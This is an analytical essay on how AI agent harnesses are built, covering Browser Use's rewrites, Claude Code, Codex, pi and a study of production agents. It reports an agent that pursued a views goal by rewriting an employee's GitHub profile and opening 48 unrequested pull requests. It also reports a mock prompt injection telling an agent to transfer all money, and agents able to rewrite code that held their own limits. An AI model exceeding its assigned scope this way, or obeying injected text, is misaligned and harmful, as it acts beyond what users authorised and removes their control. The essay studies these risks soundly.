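A browser turns each web page into a tree of elements, the document object model or DOM. The first Browser Use agents needed thousands of lines of code to make this tree usable for a model. The code extracted and numbered the buttons, links and fields so that the model could choose one to click, then found that element again and clicked it. A message manager controlled what the model received. The model already chose each action, so the rewrites mainly changed the tools and the surrounding code, as the move from SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent did.

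The library used Playwright, which programmers mostly use for testing websites, to carry out the model's commands. Nick Sweeting's *Closer to the Metal* explains why the company stopped using it. Playwright's Python version sends every command to a separate relay program, which translates it into the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the protocol other programs use to control Chrome. This extra step caused noticeable delay because the agent made thousands of calls to check things such as an element's position. The relay, the Python program and the browser could also end up with different records of what was open. If a tab crashed, the relay could wait forever for a reply, and the only remedy was to kill the relay and reconnect.

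The company announced on 19 August 2025, in *We switched from Playwright to CDP*, that nothing it made ran on Playwright any more. Sweeting reported large gains in speed but gave no figures. He listed ten ways a Chrome tab can crash. Playwright had handled about half of them well, and the company set out to cover them all with "watchdogs", services that respond to events such as a crash or an unexpected download. In CDP, a tab and a frame embedded from another site can be separate "targets", and a program has to send each command to the right one. The model itself still didn't use the protocol, and Sweeting concluded that the company's agents "shouldn't have to know the nuances of CDP Targets".

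### The loop and its two repairs

Five months later the company rewrote its agent from scratch. Gregor Zunic, its co-founder and chief technology officer, explained why in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, dated 16 January 2026. The old agent had worked, but the company's own framework got in the way of every experiment. Zunic's team studied Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, then built what he calls "just a for-loop of messages". The new agent could send CDP commands directly and use Chrome's extension interfaces, which reach some things CDP doesn't. Like Ronacher, Zunic wrote his own thin layer for connecting to different companies' models.

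Zunic argues that agent frameworks fail because "their action spaces are incomplete", meaning that eventually a task needs an action the developer didn't provide. He also claims that 99% of the work is in the model, but he doesn't base that figure on any measurement. By his own account, the plain loop needed repairs before it worked.

The loop in the shop example ends when the model replies without a tool call. Zunic found that web agents often finished too early under this rule, especially when they were missing some information. A model that writes "I'll check the second page next", and forgets to request the page, ends the run as surely as one that has finished. He therefore added a `done` tool, and an agent working on its own now stops only when the model calls it. With the second repair included, the loop looks roughly like this:

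```
while True:
    reply = call_model(messages, tools)
    messages.append(reply)
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "done":
            stop(call.message)
        messages.append(run(call))
    delete_old_snapshots(messages, keep=3)
```

Zunic kept the old rule for quick interactive sessions, where a user can reply. The agreed line that ends a mini-SWE-agent run serves the same purpose as `done`. Both prevent a model from signaling success by accident, but neither checks whether the work is right, so a model can still signal success too soon.

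The last line of the loop deals with page snapshots. Each time the agent reads the browser's state, it gets the page's elements and a screenshot, which together can easily be 50 KB or more. Ten snapshots make 500 KB and twenty make 1 MB. By then, Zunic reports, the model loses track of its task and tries to use elements that no longer exist, and eventually the run hits the context limit and crashes. Every call resends the history, so ten calls, each made after a new 50 KB snapshot, send a total of 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2,750 KB of snapshots.

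| Snapshots of 50 KB each | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the context, keeping all | 500 KB | 1,000 KB |
| In the context, keeping the last three | 150 KB | 150 KB |
| Sent in total, keeping all | 2,750 KB | 10,500 KB |
| Sent in total, keeping the last three | 1,350 KB | 2,850 KB |

Zunic accepts that deleting the fourth-newest snapshot loses some caching, since the provider must process the three newer ones again. SWE-agent shortened old results in much the same way in 2024. mini-SWE-agent dropped that step, but it handles shell output, which is usually far smaller than a web page.

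Zunic classes five other jobs as operations, or "ops": retrying failed calls after growing delays, handling rate limits, recovering connections, compaction and counting tokens. He calls them solved problems, necessary but separate from the agent. Larsen Cundric, the company's first engineer, makes them sound much less solved in *Everything I Got Wrong in the Last 4,000 Commits* (2026). The company's agents run in small virtual machines that sleep between requests. When a machine wakes, all its network connections are dead, but the program still treats them as open. Cundric's first fix, in February 2026, a month after Zunic's post, crashed the machine. His second relied on a timer that also stopped during sleep. He finally rebuilt the connection for every request. The short agent loop ran on top of a year of Cundric's work, in which he made over 4,000 changes to the company's code.

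### An agent that edits its own tools

In a second post, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, published on 19 April 2026, Zunic concluded that the first rewrite had not gone far enough. The company had stopped wrapping the model but was "still wrapping its tools". This is a little odd, since the January post had already promised the model raw CDP commands. The clear change was that the model could now rewrite the commands it was given.

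The result, Browser Harness, had four files and about 600 lines:

| File | Lines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `run.py` | 13 | Runs the Python that the model writes |
| `helpers.py` | 192 | Short functions that send CDP commands, which the agent may edit |
| `daemon.py` | 220 | Keeps the connection to Chrome open |
| `SKILL.md` | About 175 | Instructions for the model |

Users install Browser Harness in Claude Code or Codex, which supplies the model loop, the file-editing tools and the handling of history. The 600 lines therefore aren't a like-for-like replacement for the old agent, just as Burleigh's four tools weren't for his research pipeline.

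Zunic's main example is a function that his team forgot to write. Partway through a task the agent had to upload a file. It searched `helpers.py` for an upload function, found none, and added one built on a CDP command, in outline like this:

```
def upload_file(element, path):
    cdp("DOM.setFileInputFiles", node=element, files=[path])
```

The file grew from 192 lines to 199, the upload worked, and the team noticed the edit only when they looked at the record of code changes. Later the agent tried to upload a 12 MB file and hit a limit of about 10 MB per message. It read the error and switched to sending the file in pieces. With a fixed set of tools, the missing function would probably have ended the task or made the agent look for a workaround.

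Browser Harness also dropped the crash handlers. The company had written one for each kind of failure, including crashed tabs, lost targets and graphics-process crashes, and had to revise them to match Chrome's internals. Now the model receives the error, connects to a new target and tries again. In his launch post on Hacker News, Zunic explained that the handlers had existed because problems such as a native pop-up window could leave the agent completely stuck. The company could either write code to prevent each problem or give the model a tool for it, but there were so many problems that the model would have needed far too many tools. A model that knows the protocol can handle them with Chrome's existing commands. He also described a silent failure, in which a ready-made `click()` returns success although nothing has happened on the page.

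Zunic quoted Sweeting's conclusion about CDP targets and withdrew it: "Turns out we were wrong." He now thought the model should be allowed to see the protocol's complexities. But Sweeting may well have been right in August 2025. Zunic himself wrote that models know CDP well "these days", and neither man reports trying the raw protocol with the models available that summer. Zunic also doesn't say how often the new agent recovers from a crash. That figure matters because Sweeting had found that rare failures lower success rates over thousands of steps, and a few successful recoveries can't show whether the model handles those failures better than the watchdogs did.

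### What the company's benchmarks can separate

The two rewrite posts include no before-and-after success rates. They also omit which model the old agent used and which one wrote the upload function. Zunic offered a Mac Mini to the first person to find a task, other than captchas and two-factor logins, that Browser Harness failed. He said he had been trying to break it for a week.

Most of the scores Browser Use has since published measure models. In *Browser Agent Benchmark* (2026), Alexander Yue ran different models in the company's free, open-source library on 100 hard web tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 35.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.0%. Browser Use Cloud, the company's paid agent, scored 78% at the benchmark's launch. Yue credits its lead to the whole system, including captcha solving, proxies that help it avoid being blocked, and a purpose-built agent. A few months later,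 in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 overtook Browser Use Cloud by scoring 80.0% in the free library, although the run cost $580.87, according to *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*.

*How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, by chief executive Magnus Müller, comes closer to testing a design change. It reports a score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites. Müller says the biggest improvement came from adding Python, which let the agent write code to extract data as well as click and type. This supports Zunic's case for broader tools. But Müller gives no score without Python, and he attributes the rest of the improvement to fixing "hundreds of edge cases", the kind of work Zunic hoped to leave to the model. The company also replaced the benchmark's usual judge with its own.

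Browser Use's *Browser Harness* (2026) reports the most useful test, from 14 October 2026. The company gave Codex, running GPT-6 Luna, four tools for controlling a browser and tested each on the same 100 tasks.

| Tool | Mean score out of 100 | Fully solved | Median input tokens | Median model cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Harness | 60.4 | 11% | 2.1 million | $0.042 | 9.0 min |
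| Playwright MCP | 60.0 | 11% | 4.4 million | $0.066 | 8.3 min |
| Chrome DevTools MCP | 61.0 | 11% | 6.7 million | $0.097 | 8.7 min |
| agent-browser | 56.3 | 9% | 3.3 million | $0.056 | 11.2 min |

"No tool wins on score," the company wrote, and the differences are all small enough to be due to chance. The company deserves credit for publishing a result that doesn't flatter its product. Playwright MCP, which gives a model Playwright as a set of ready-made functions, did as well as Browser Harness, which lets the model write its own. If ready-made functions seriously limited models, Browser Harness should have scored higher. It used less than half as many tokens as Playwright MCP, so its design probably saves money, though not time.

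Even this test doesn't measure the effect of either rewrite, because the four tools didn't include the company's earlier agent. It also used a later version of Browser Harness and one inexpensive model, with one run per task. The agent fully solved 11 tasks in 100, so many tasks could qualify for the Mac Mini, though the failures may be due more to the model than to the harness.

On its public *Benchmarks* page, the company ranks the same four tools by "tasks per 10M tokens", which puts Browser Harness first with 4.7. That number is 10 million divided by the median tokens per task, and it counts every task attempted, including the 89% that the agent didn't fully solve.

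Changing the model makes a much bigger difference than changing the browser tool. For *Best model for browser agents* (2026), Browser Use ran the AI labs' models on 180 tasks from the same generation of the benchmark, using BrowserCode, a coding agent it built around a port of Browser Harness. Scores ranged from 31.0 to 81.3 depending on the model and how much it reasoned, and GPT-6 Luna alone scored from 36.2 to 69.2. The four browser tools were less than five points apart. These results are evidence against the claim in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) that reliable web agents need better architecture "instead of better LLMs". The same paper argues that security requires limits written in code rather than a model's judgement, and the company's experience supports this.

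### What "then restrict" leaves to be added

Zunic's rule for building agents is "Start with maximal capability, then restrict." He described the restriction step in *What Happens When You Give your Agent Maximum Freedom*, published in March 2026, between the two rewrites. Instructions in the prompt didn't restrict the agent well. Told to fetch data in parallel, it still went through 249 countries one at a time, presumably because most of the Python in its training data was written that way. The company then added a check that inspects the model's code before running it and returns an error if it finds such a loop, and the agent immediately rewrote the code. Developers who, like Burleigh, move a procedure from code into a prompt may also find that the model doesn't reliably follow it.

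A check of this kind corrects mistakes a model makes while doing its task, but it is a weaker defence when the agent can edit the code that contains it. In April, Zunic wrote that everything above Chrome was rewriteable, so a limit placed in `helpers.py` was only a default that the agent could change. A later package page for *Browser Harness* describes about 1,000 lines, with a protected core and a separate file for the agent's own helpers. Protecting the core should stop the agent from breaking its connection to Chrome, but the agent can still send the browser any command the protocol allows.

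An agent that writes its own helpers is also harder to predict. Notte, a competitor, argues that a harness that modifies itself suits research better than a service that "has to behave the same way at 3am". A helper that works on one site may fail on another, but it stays in the file for later tasks. Developers who want repeatable behaviour have to review and test what the agent adds, or freeze the file once it works.

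Browser Harness normally works in the user's own Chrome, with the user's logins, and asks for approval once for the whole browser, whereas Anthropic's Claude in Chrome can ask site by site. The AI Agent Index, which catalogues agent products, found no actions for which Browser Use required the user's approval, though users can pause or stop the agent. When Zunic launched the harness on Hacker News, one reader replied with a mock instruction to find all financial accounts and transfer the money, the kind of text an attacker might hide in a web page. A commenter answering for the company wrote that it would be crazy if Opus 4.7 let this happen, an answer that relies on the model to refuse.

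A month later, */goal + Browser Use Box Is Dangerous* (2026) described an agent taking drastic steps without any attacker involved. Shawn Pana, an employee, had asked an agent on one of the company's hosted machines to get a product demo 1,000 views on TikTok, then forgot about it for seven and a half hours. The agent posted two videos, which got 192 views in total. It also rewrote his GitHub profile as an advertisement and opened 48 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 23 of the company's projects. At least one, to the paid product, was merged.

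The agent made the pull requests with a command-line program that Pana had logged in to GitHub, so restrictions on its browser tools wouldn't have stopped them. It left his email and Slack alone because he had never given it access to them. Pana now advises users to decide which accounts an agent can use before setting its goal, to give it the narrowest login possible, and to include a stop condition. Narrow logins restrict the agent no matter what helpers it writes, because GitHub enforces them, but the model can ignore a stop condition that exists only in the prompt.

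## Claude Code, Codex and the code around the loop

Browser Harness and Burleigh's research skill both borrow their loop from a coding product. People who argue for model loops often cite two such products, Claude Code and Codex, as proof that a loop is enough. These products are strong evidence that the design works, but they began as loops, so they can't show what a team gains by replacing a workflow with one.

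Claude Code began as an experiment by Boris Cherny, who joined Anthropic in September 2024. He confirmed to the journalist Casey Newton that he was only trying to learn the company's API. In the interview *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he recalls rewriting an example program in TypeScript and testing what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do with a shell. He asked it what music he was listening to, and it wrote a script that looked up the answer in his music player. He later told The Pragmatic Engineer that developers should give a model tools and let it run programs, "but you don't make it a component of this larger system".

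OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. Bolin calls the loop the tool's core logic and doesn't mention an earlier version with fixed steps.

### One request through Codex

Bolin follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before calling the model, Codex assembles a list of five messages:

1. The permission rules, including which folders the shell tool may write to and when the model should ask the user before running a command
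2. Any extra instructions from the user's settings file
3. The user's standing instructions, which Codex gathers from several places
4. The current folder and the type of shell
5. The request itself

OpenAI's server puts its own system message, the tool descriptions and Codex's general instructions in front of this list. The tools include a shell, a tool for updating a plan, web search and any others the user has added through MCP.

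The model replies with some reasoning and a request to print the README. Codex runs the command and adds the reasoning, the request and the file's text to the list, so the second call sends eight items. The cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary message, such as confirmation that it has added the diagram. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, Codex adds the complaint to the same list and starts the loop again.

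Much of the work around this loop is keeping the start of the list unchanged so that caching works. When the user switches folders or changes the permissions, Codex adds a new message instead of editing the old one. A bug in its first version of MCP support listed the tools in varying order, which made the provider repeat work it had already done. An MCP server can also cause this repeated work by changing its tools during a conversation, as Octomind's changing tools would.

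### Direct search in place of an index

Anthropic removed one part of Claude Code that resembled a workflow step. The blogger Vadim quotes Cherny as writing that early versions used "RAG + a local vector db", but that the team soon found "agentic search generally works better". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, fetches relevant text for a model before it answers. For code, a program splits the project into passages, turns each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the embeddings in a vector database. It then retrieves the passages closest in meaning to a question. In agentic search, the model itself looks for file names, searches for exact text and opens files.

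In the shop example, a model could search for "discount", find the call in `cart.py` and follow it to `prices.py`. An index might retrieve `discount_rate` immediately. The index would have a clearer advantage if the programmer had named the function `markdown`, because a search for "discount" would miss the definition. The model could still find it by reading `cart.py`, but that would take another turn.

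An index also has to be updated as the code changes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* gives the example of an index that returns a function the team renamed two weeks earlier, with no sign that it is out of date. Cherny also mentioned security and privacy.

Cherny's statement doesn't make clear whether the program searched the index before the model started or the model called the index as a tool. If the program did the search, Anthropic gave the model control over that step. Otherwise, it only replaced one tool with several simpler ones.

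The evidence that direct search works better is thin. *Insights on Claude Code (from Latent Space Podcast)*, by vladg, reports that the decision to use it rested on "benchmarks and vibes". According to NeuronFeed's *Augment Code challenges lean AI coding harness approach with semantic retrieval*, Cat Wu, who leads the product, later told Ars Technica that tools for searching code by meaning brought no measurable gain in Anthropic's evaluations. Augment Code, which sells a coding tool built on an index for this kind of search, replies that the benefit appears in large private codebases that models haven't seen in training. This is plausible, because familiarity with the code may hide the value of search, as memorised solutions may on SWE-bench.

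Cursor, another coding product, kept an index and reported gains from it. Kuba Rogut described Cursor's approach in a talk at AI Engineer (2026), though he works for turbopuffer, whose database Cursor uses. He pointed out that averaging over all requests understates the value of a tool that helps with only some of them.

CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 both an index and a local copy of the code. Whenever the bug report named specific files, the agents searched the code directly and ignored the index, until they were told to query it first.

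### Eighteen lines out of 1,471

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research. The loop takes up 18 of Ark's 1,471 lines of code, or 1.2%.

| Part of Ark | Lines |
|---|---|
| Repairing, checking, previewing and applying the model's edits | 346 |
| The loop's file, including the 18-line loop | 237 |
| Loading prompts, settings and the task | 181 |
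| Calling the model | 179 |
| Tools for reading, searching and testing | 163 |
| Recording what happened | 82 |
| Checking the format of replies | 70 |
| Handling the end of a run | 67 |
| Other files | 146 |

The figure of 18 understates the loop's size, because the loop calls other functions to query the model, run tools and check the final answer. The 237 lines in the loop's file, 16% of the program, are a fairer measure. The largest file handles edits, which the model writes in a format that requires correct line numbers. Ark might need less of this code with a simpler editing tool.

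Ark's instructions to the model are also longer than its loop. They grew from 13 lines to 33 as Valente found problems. The model sometimes changed files it had never opened, for example, so he added a rule to read each file before changing it. The short loop still depended on a capable model. Valente began with two Qwen models that ran on his own computer, but they often broke the reply format or produced unusable edits. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Ark solved 8 of 10 test tasks.

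Two larger studies examined the code of agents in wider use. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven used a ReAct loop as their main control structure. But 11 of the 13 combined at least two of these five patterns:

- **ReAct:** a plain model loop.
- **Generate, test, repair:** the program tests each edit and returns any failures to the model.
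- **Plan, then execute:** the model makes a plan before it starts work.
- **Several attempts:** the program starts again after a failure, or compares several results.
- **Tree search:** the program explores different continuations and pursues the promising ones.

In the shop example, the model could choose what to read and edit, while the harness runs the test after every edit. That would be a model loop with one fixed step. Aider, an early coding agent, similarly checks each edit for errors and can send them back to the model up to three times.

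In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied 11 agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and classed nine as plain loops of action and observation. That share is higher than Rombaut's, partly because he included research systems such as Agentless, while they looked mostly at products. Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic hadn't published its source. Barbaste and colleagues used a copy of the source that circulated in March 2026, so the current product may differ.

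None of the 11 agents runs on a general agent framework such as LangChain, and none uses embeddings to search code. OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, does connect to different models through the Vercel library that Ronacher criticised. Companies whose main product is a harness have more reason to write their own than a company like Octomind, which sells software tests, so their choice is weak evidence that everyone should avoid frameworks.

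The 11 programs vary widely in size. Barbaste and colleagues put mini-SWE-agent at about 5,000 lines, Claude Code at more than 500,000 and Codex at about 1.1 million. These figures are rough, and Willison counted 9,000 lines for mini-SWE-agent. Size is also a poor measure of how much help a model needs, because it includes code for other purposes. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for its terminal, web and desktop versions and for programs that connect to it, and Codex includes a voice feature.

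### What the rest of the code does

**Permissions** decide whether a tool call runs. Claude Code checks a call against fixed rules, has a model classify it if the rules don't decide, and asks the user as a last resort. A background sub-agent can't ask the user, so the harness refuses any call that would need approval. Codex has similar layers. A rule might always allow `git status`, which only displays information. If a command would need the user's approval, a second model can review it, and Codex blocks the command if that review fails or takes too long. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has 3,200 lines of approval code, more than twice as long as Ark. Some of its bans, such as the one on deleting the whole file system, still apply when the user turns off approvals.

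**Sandboxing** limits what a command can do once it runs. Codex uses operating system controls on Linux, macOS and Windows to restrict access to files and the network. It keeps a project's version history read-only even when the rest of the folder is writable. Claude Code's sandbox is optional. Barbaste and colleagues rank sandboxing among the features that take the most work to build, at several thousand lines of code. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

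Seven of the 11 agents **shorten the history** by asking a model to summarise the conversation once it reaches a set length. Claude Code does this when about 13,000 tokens remain before its working limit, while Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, does it at half the model's limit. If both had a limit of 200,000 tokens, Claude Code would summarise at about 187,000 and Gemini CLI at 100,000. Claude Code then reloads up to five files, since a summary may omit details the model still needs. Gemini CLI keeps the latest 30% of the conversation word for word.

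Codex originally shortened the conversation history only when the user typed a command. It now does so automatically through an OpenAI service, which returns a shorter version containing an encrypted item that represents the model's understanding of the conversation. Developers can't read this item to find out what the model has kept.

**Error recovery** covers failures of the model as well as the network. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, and after 30 turns it also asks a model whether the agent is stuck. OpenCode checks with the user after three identical calls. Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in Claude Code or Codex, although Yao and colleagues had observed in 2022 that models often repeated themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently rely on their models, or on the user, to stop the repetition.

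Nine of the 11 agents have **sub-agents**. Codex can give a sub-agent the whole conversation or only its latest turns, but it removes intermediate tool calls and reasoning, so the sub-agent may have to reopen files that the main agent has already read.

### Plans, coordinators and final checks

Zechner, an Austrian programmer who used Claude Code from April 2025, remembered it as "much more basic" then. Claude Code and Codex have both since gained structure. The coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral now all have a planning mode, in which the program lets the model read files but not change the project until the user moves on to the next stage. The model still chooses its steps within each stage.

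Claude Code also has an optional coordinator mode, in which a lead agent assigns work to other agents in four phases: research, synthesis, implementation and verification. These other agents can use 16 of Claude Code's 43 tools. The design resembles Open Deep Research, with loops inside a prescribed sequence. Codex can launch a separate agent for each row of a spreadsheet and collect the answers in a common format. The model decides whether to start this process, but the program then goes through the rows as an ordinary workflow would.

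Other agents have added checks on the model's decision to stop. Hermes rejects a final answer if the model has changed code without testing it afterwards. OpenHands, an open-source agent, can have a second model judge each finished run and send the agent back to work. Unlike Browser Use's `done` tool, these checks look for evidence that the model finished the job.

Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 versions of most of these agents and found that developers had also removed features and instructions. Mistral replaced an editing tool that gave hints when text nearly matched with one that accepts only exact matches. OpenAI's newest instructions for Codex no longer include rules against committing code without permission or making unrelated fixes. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that models had learned to behave this way without being told, but they didn't test whether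 behaviour stayed the same without the rules. But even mini-SWE-agent gained a time limit and a cap on badly formatted replies.

### What Zechner left out of pi

By late 2025, Mario Zechner thought Claude Code had become "a spaceship with 80% of functionality I have no use for". He disliked how its instructions and tools changed with each release, and wanted to control everything that entered the model's context. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes pi, the agent he wrote instead. Pi has no turn limit, and its four default tools read, write and edit files and run shell commands. Its instructions and tool descriptions together take fewer than 1,000 tokens.

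| Left out | Zechner's reason | What he uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | An agent with private data, code execution and network access can get around them | A container, for users who want protection |
| Built-in to-do lists | Models have to keep them up to date and often get confused | A text file |
| Planning mode | Asking the model not to edit is usually enough | A conversation or a written plan |
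| MCP | Descriptions of unused tools fill the context | Command-line programs with instructions the model reads when needed |
| Background commands | They need extra code to track and control | `tmux`, a program that keeps terminal sessions running |
| Sub-agents | The user can't follow what they do | Another copy of pi, started from the shell |

He supports his objection to MCP with token counts. The tool descriptions for Playwright MCP take 13,700 tokens and those for Chrome DevTools MCP take 18,000, which he puts at 7% to 9% of the context before any work begins. His argument against permission checks is less complete, because asking before a deletion can still prevent an accident, even if a malicious instruction may well get past the checks.

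Zechner tested pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, with five attempts at each task. He took pi's leaderboard position as support for his design, and noted that Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own agent with only a terminal session, also did well. But he compared pi with products that ran their makers' own models, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the features pi lacks. An automated test also can't measure much of the value of planning modes and permission requests, which exist for users. Zechner noticed more errors once the US West Coast came online, and began a second run restricted to certain hours in Europe.

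pi didn't stay as small as its first description suggests. By July 2026 it had between 80,000 and 110,000 lines, according to Barbaste and colleagues, with about 790 in the core of the loop. It had gained automatic summaries, which Zechner had planned from the start, and connections to 35 model providers. Most of the features he rejected were still missing from the core, but users could add many of them as extensions. An example permission check takes about 80 lines, and an example sub-agent tool about 1,000. pi therefore shows that many features can be optional, though not that users can do without them.

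### Teams that rebuilt on a supplier's agent

Zechner left a supplier's harness to write his own. In *We threw out our agent* (2026), a company that automates office work in old web portals and Windows programs describes doing the opposite. After running its own harness, written in Go, for 18 months, it spent four months rebuilding its system on Anthropic's harness and virtual machines from Daytona. The company reports that its browser agents became 80% cheaper, up to 90% faster and "just as reliable".

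The new agents can do much more than the old ones. If a customer wanted to combine some data with the agent's output and enter it in a form, the model used to have to work through the data itself, but now it can write a program to do it. Agents can also save files, reuse code from earlier runs and sometimes write scripts that bypass a website's pages. These abilities could easily explain large savings on repeated tasks. The company might have achieved some of those savings by giving its old harness a virtual machine and a shell, so the 80% doesn't measure what it gained by deleting code.

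The company says it removed most of its Go harness but gives no line count. Anthropic now provides the compaction, sub-agents and context management that the company used to maintain itself, and Daytona runs the machines. If Anthropic's harness is close to the size of Claude Code, the whole system probably contains more code than before, though the company maintains less of it.

The company also expects models to work best in the harnesses their makers use in training. This fits Anthropic's report that Claude is more reliable with the tools it trained on. But this dependence makes it harder to switch suppliers, since another company's model might not work as well in Anthropic's harness.

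TeachClaw's *Why Claude Agent SDK is our agent runtime* describes a similar change. On 31 March 2026, the team replaced its connection to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building on the same harness as Claude Code. The change removed a net 359 lines of code. OpenClaw had already supplied most of the system, so the team mostly replaced one outside dependency with another. It valued the easier maintenance more than the shorter program. When Anthropic changes how its tools or messages work, the team can update the library instead of repairing its own code.

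Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists security, permissions and saved state among the burdens that its paid service can take over, but some of the work stays with the customer. ClearTax, which runs a few dozen internal agents on the Claude Agent SDK, found that almost all its hard problems concerned governance. Each agent acts with the identity and permissions of the employee who asked for help, and Anthropic can't decide what those permissions should be.

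Other teams have moved away from vendors' harnesses. Motion Engineering's *We built our own custom harness, was it worth it?* describes a marketing agent that began on the Claude Agent SDK and now runs on the company's own code. Bitrise's *Why we ditched frontier AI agents and built our own* reports that an in-house agent matched Claude Code's performance in the company's tests. Bitrise wanted to avoid depending on one vendor's product, though it still used Anthropic's models.

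LiteLLM's team found that the Claude Agent SDK started a separate command-line session for each run and ran out of memory at about one request a minute. They moved to OpenCode, whose memory use grew more slowly, and wrote a layer that lets them switch harnesses by changing a setting.

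## Deployed systems that keep written workflows

The teams described so far chose to write about their own rewrites. Developers have little reason to write about a workflow they left alone, and several of the companies that published accounts sell the models or libraries the new design depends on. Most of the accounts are also about coding, research or web browsing. These accounts can't show how common such rewrites are among companies that run agents for insurance, human resources or customer support.

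Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Their main survey results cover only 86 systems that were in production or on trial with real users. The study first appeared in December 2025, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, published it in 2026.

### Their own code, but fixed steps

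Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 had written their own implementation with direct calls to a model. Two of the others used LangChain or LangGraph, and one used DSPy, a library that can optimise prompts automatically. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. Since only three teams used a framework, at least 13 of those 16 used none. For these teams, writing their own code was a separate decision from letting the model choose the order of steps. The same was true of Octomind, which dropped LangChain but still expected to write mainly sequential code.

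| Finding | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built without a third-party framework | Interviews | 17 of 20 |
| Used a structured workflow | Interviews | 16 of 20 |
| Used a third-party framework | Survey, 29 answers | 61% |
| Ran at most ten steps before a person intervened | Survey, 60 answers | 68% |
| Ran fewer than five steps before a person intervened | Survey, 60 answers | 47% |

"Structured workflow" is a broad category here, covering pipelines with more than 20 configured subtasks and apparently also single agents that look things up through tool calls. Some of these agents may be small model loops. Only one team let its agent explore without the constraints of a structured workflow.

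Frameworks were much more common in the survey than in the interviews. The survey's 61% comes from 29 answers, so sampling error alone could move it by about 18 points in either direction, but the choice of participants probably explains more of the difference. Fifteen of the interviewed teams worked at mature or late-stage organisations, which can more easily maintain their own code. The researchers found many survey respondents through an online course, a summit, a meetup and social media.

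Pan and colleagues conclude that teams come to prefer their own code as their systems mature, but their evidence is thin. Only two teams reported leaving a framework. They had used one such as CrewAI for prototypes, then wrote their own code for production to reduce dependencies. The paper describes these teams as survey respondents in one place and as interviewees in another. Frameworks were also about as common among deployed systems as in the whole survey, which included prototypes and research projects. This suggests that most teams decide early whether to use a framework and keep to that decision.

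The step counts don't show whether code or a model chose the steps. Pan and colleagues cite the 68% as evidence of "static workflows", but that share would also include the loop in the shop example, which needed only three turns of tool calls, and ReAct, which Yao and colleagues stopped after seven steps at most. (Pan and colleagues give the limit as both "at most 10" and "fewer than 10" steps.) Experimental systems tended to run longer, which the researchers attribute to developers tightening control before deployment. Another possibility is that highly autonomous projects seldom reach deployment.

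The researchers ask readers to treat their results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They recruited largely through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also relied on engineers' accounts and did not audit the systems. Of the 20 systems discussed in the interviews, 14 were in production and six were in pilot, though the paper's passage on frameworks calls them all production deployments.

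The study mostly describes practice just before the arrival of the late-2025 models that Burleigh credited for his own switch. The interviews were ending by then, and ten teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3 as their models.

### An insurance approval in fixed stages

One of the 20 agents helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval and obtain it. Its code always follows the same sequence: look up the patient's coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identify risks. Within each stage, the agent decides for itself how to do the work. In outline, the design might look like this:

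```
coverage  = run_agent("Look up the coverage.", request)
necessity = run_agent("Review medical necessity.", request, coverage)
risks     = run_agent("Identify risks.", request, coverage, necessity)
send_for_review(coverage, necessity, risks)
```

During the coverage stage, for example, an agent could open the patient's policy, find a reference to a separate list of exclusions, and read that next. It couldn't skip the medical review, even if the treatment looked routine. But if that review turned up a second insurance policy, the agent couldn't return to the coverage stage in this version of the code. Bailiss described the same limitation in a graph whose analysis agent couldn't ask for more research.

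Open Deep Research also runs loops inside fixed phases, but Martin reached that design by loosening a stricter workflow. The insurance team took its stages from the procedure staff already followed. Pan and colleagues found that companies usually worked this way, adapting an existing business process and giving parts of it to an agent.

The insurance agent gets very slow feedback on its mistakes. The team may learn of an error only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. A second model rates its confidence in each answer. Answers with low ratings go to human experts, who also check a random sample of the rest.

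### Why the teams kept control

Burleigh would keep a pipeline for weaker models or for users who need an answer in seconds. Neither condition applied to most of these teams. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, mostly leading ones, and 66% of the survey respondents who answered a question about speed could wait minutes or longer for a response. The teams wanted predictable behaviour and a person who could review the work before it took effect.

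The lack of fast checks outside coding is probably the strongest reason for keeping written workflows. A coding agent can compile its program and run tests, so it can catch many of its own errors. An AI agent that misreads an insurance policy has no such test to catch the mistake. The mistake passes into the next stage, and a longer run gives it more chances to spread. The one team that allowed unconstrained exploration was migrating software to new versions of Spark, a data-processing system. The team ran the agent in a sandbox and tested the results before accepting them.

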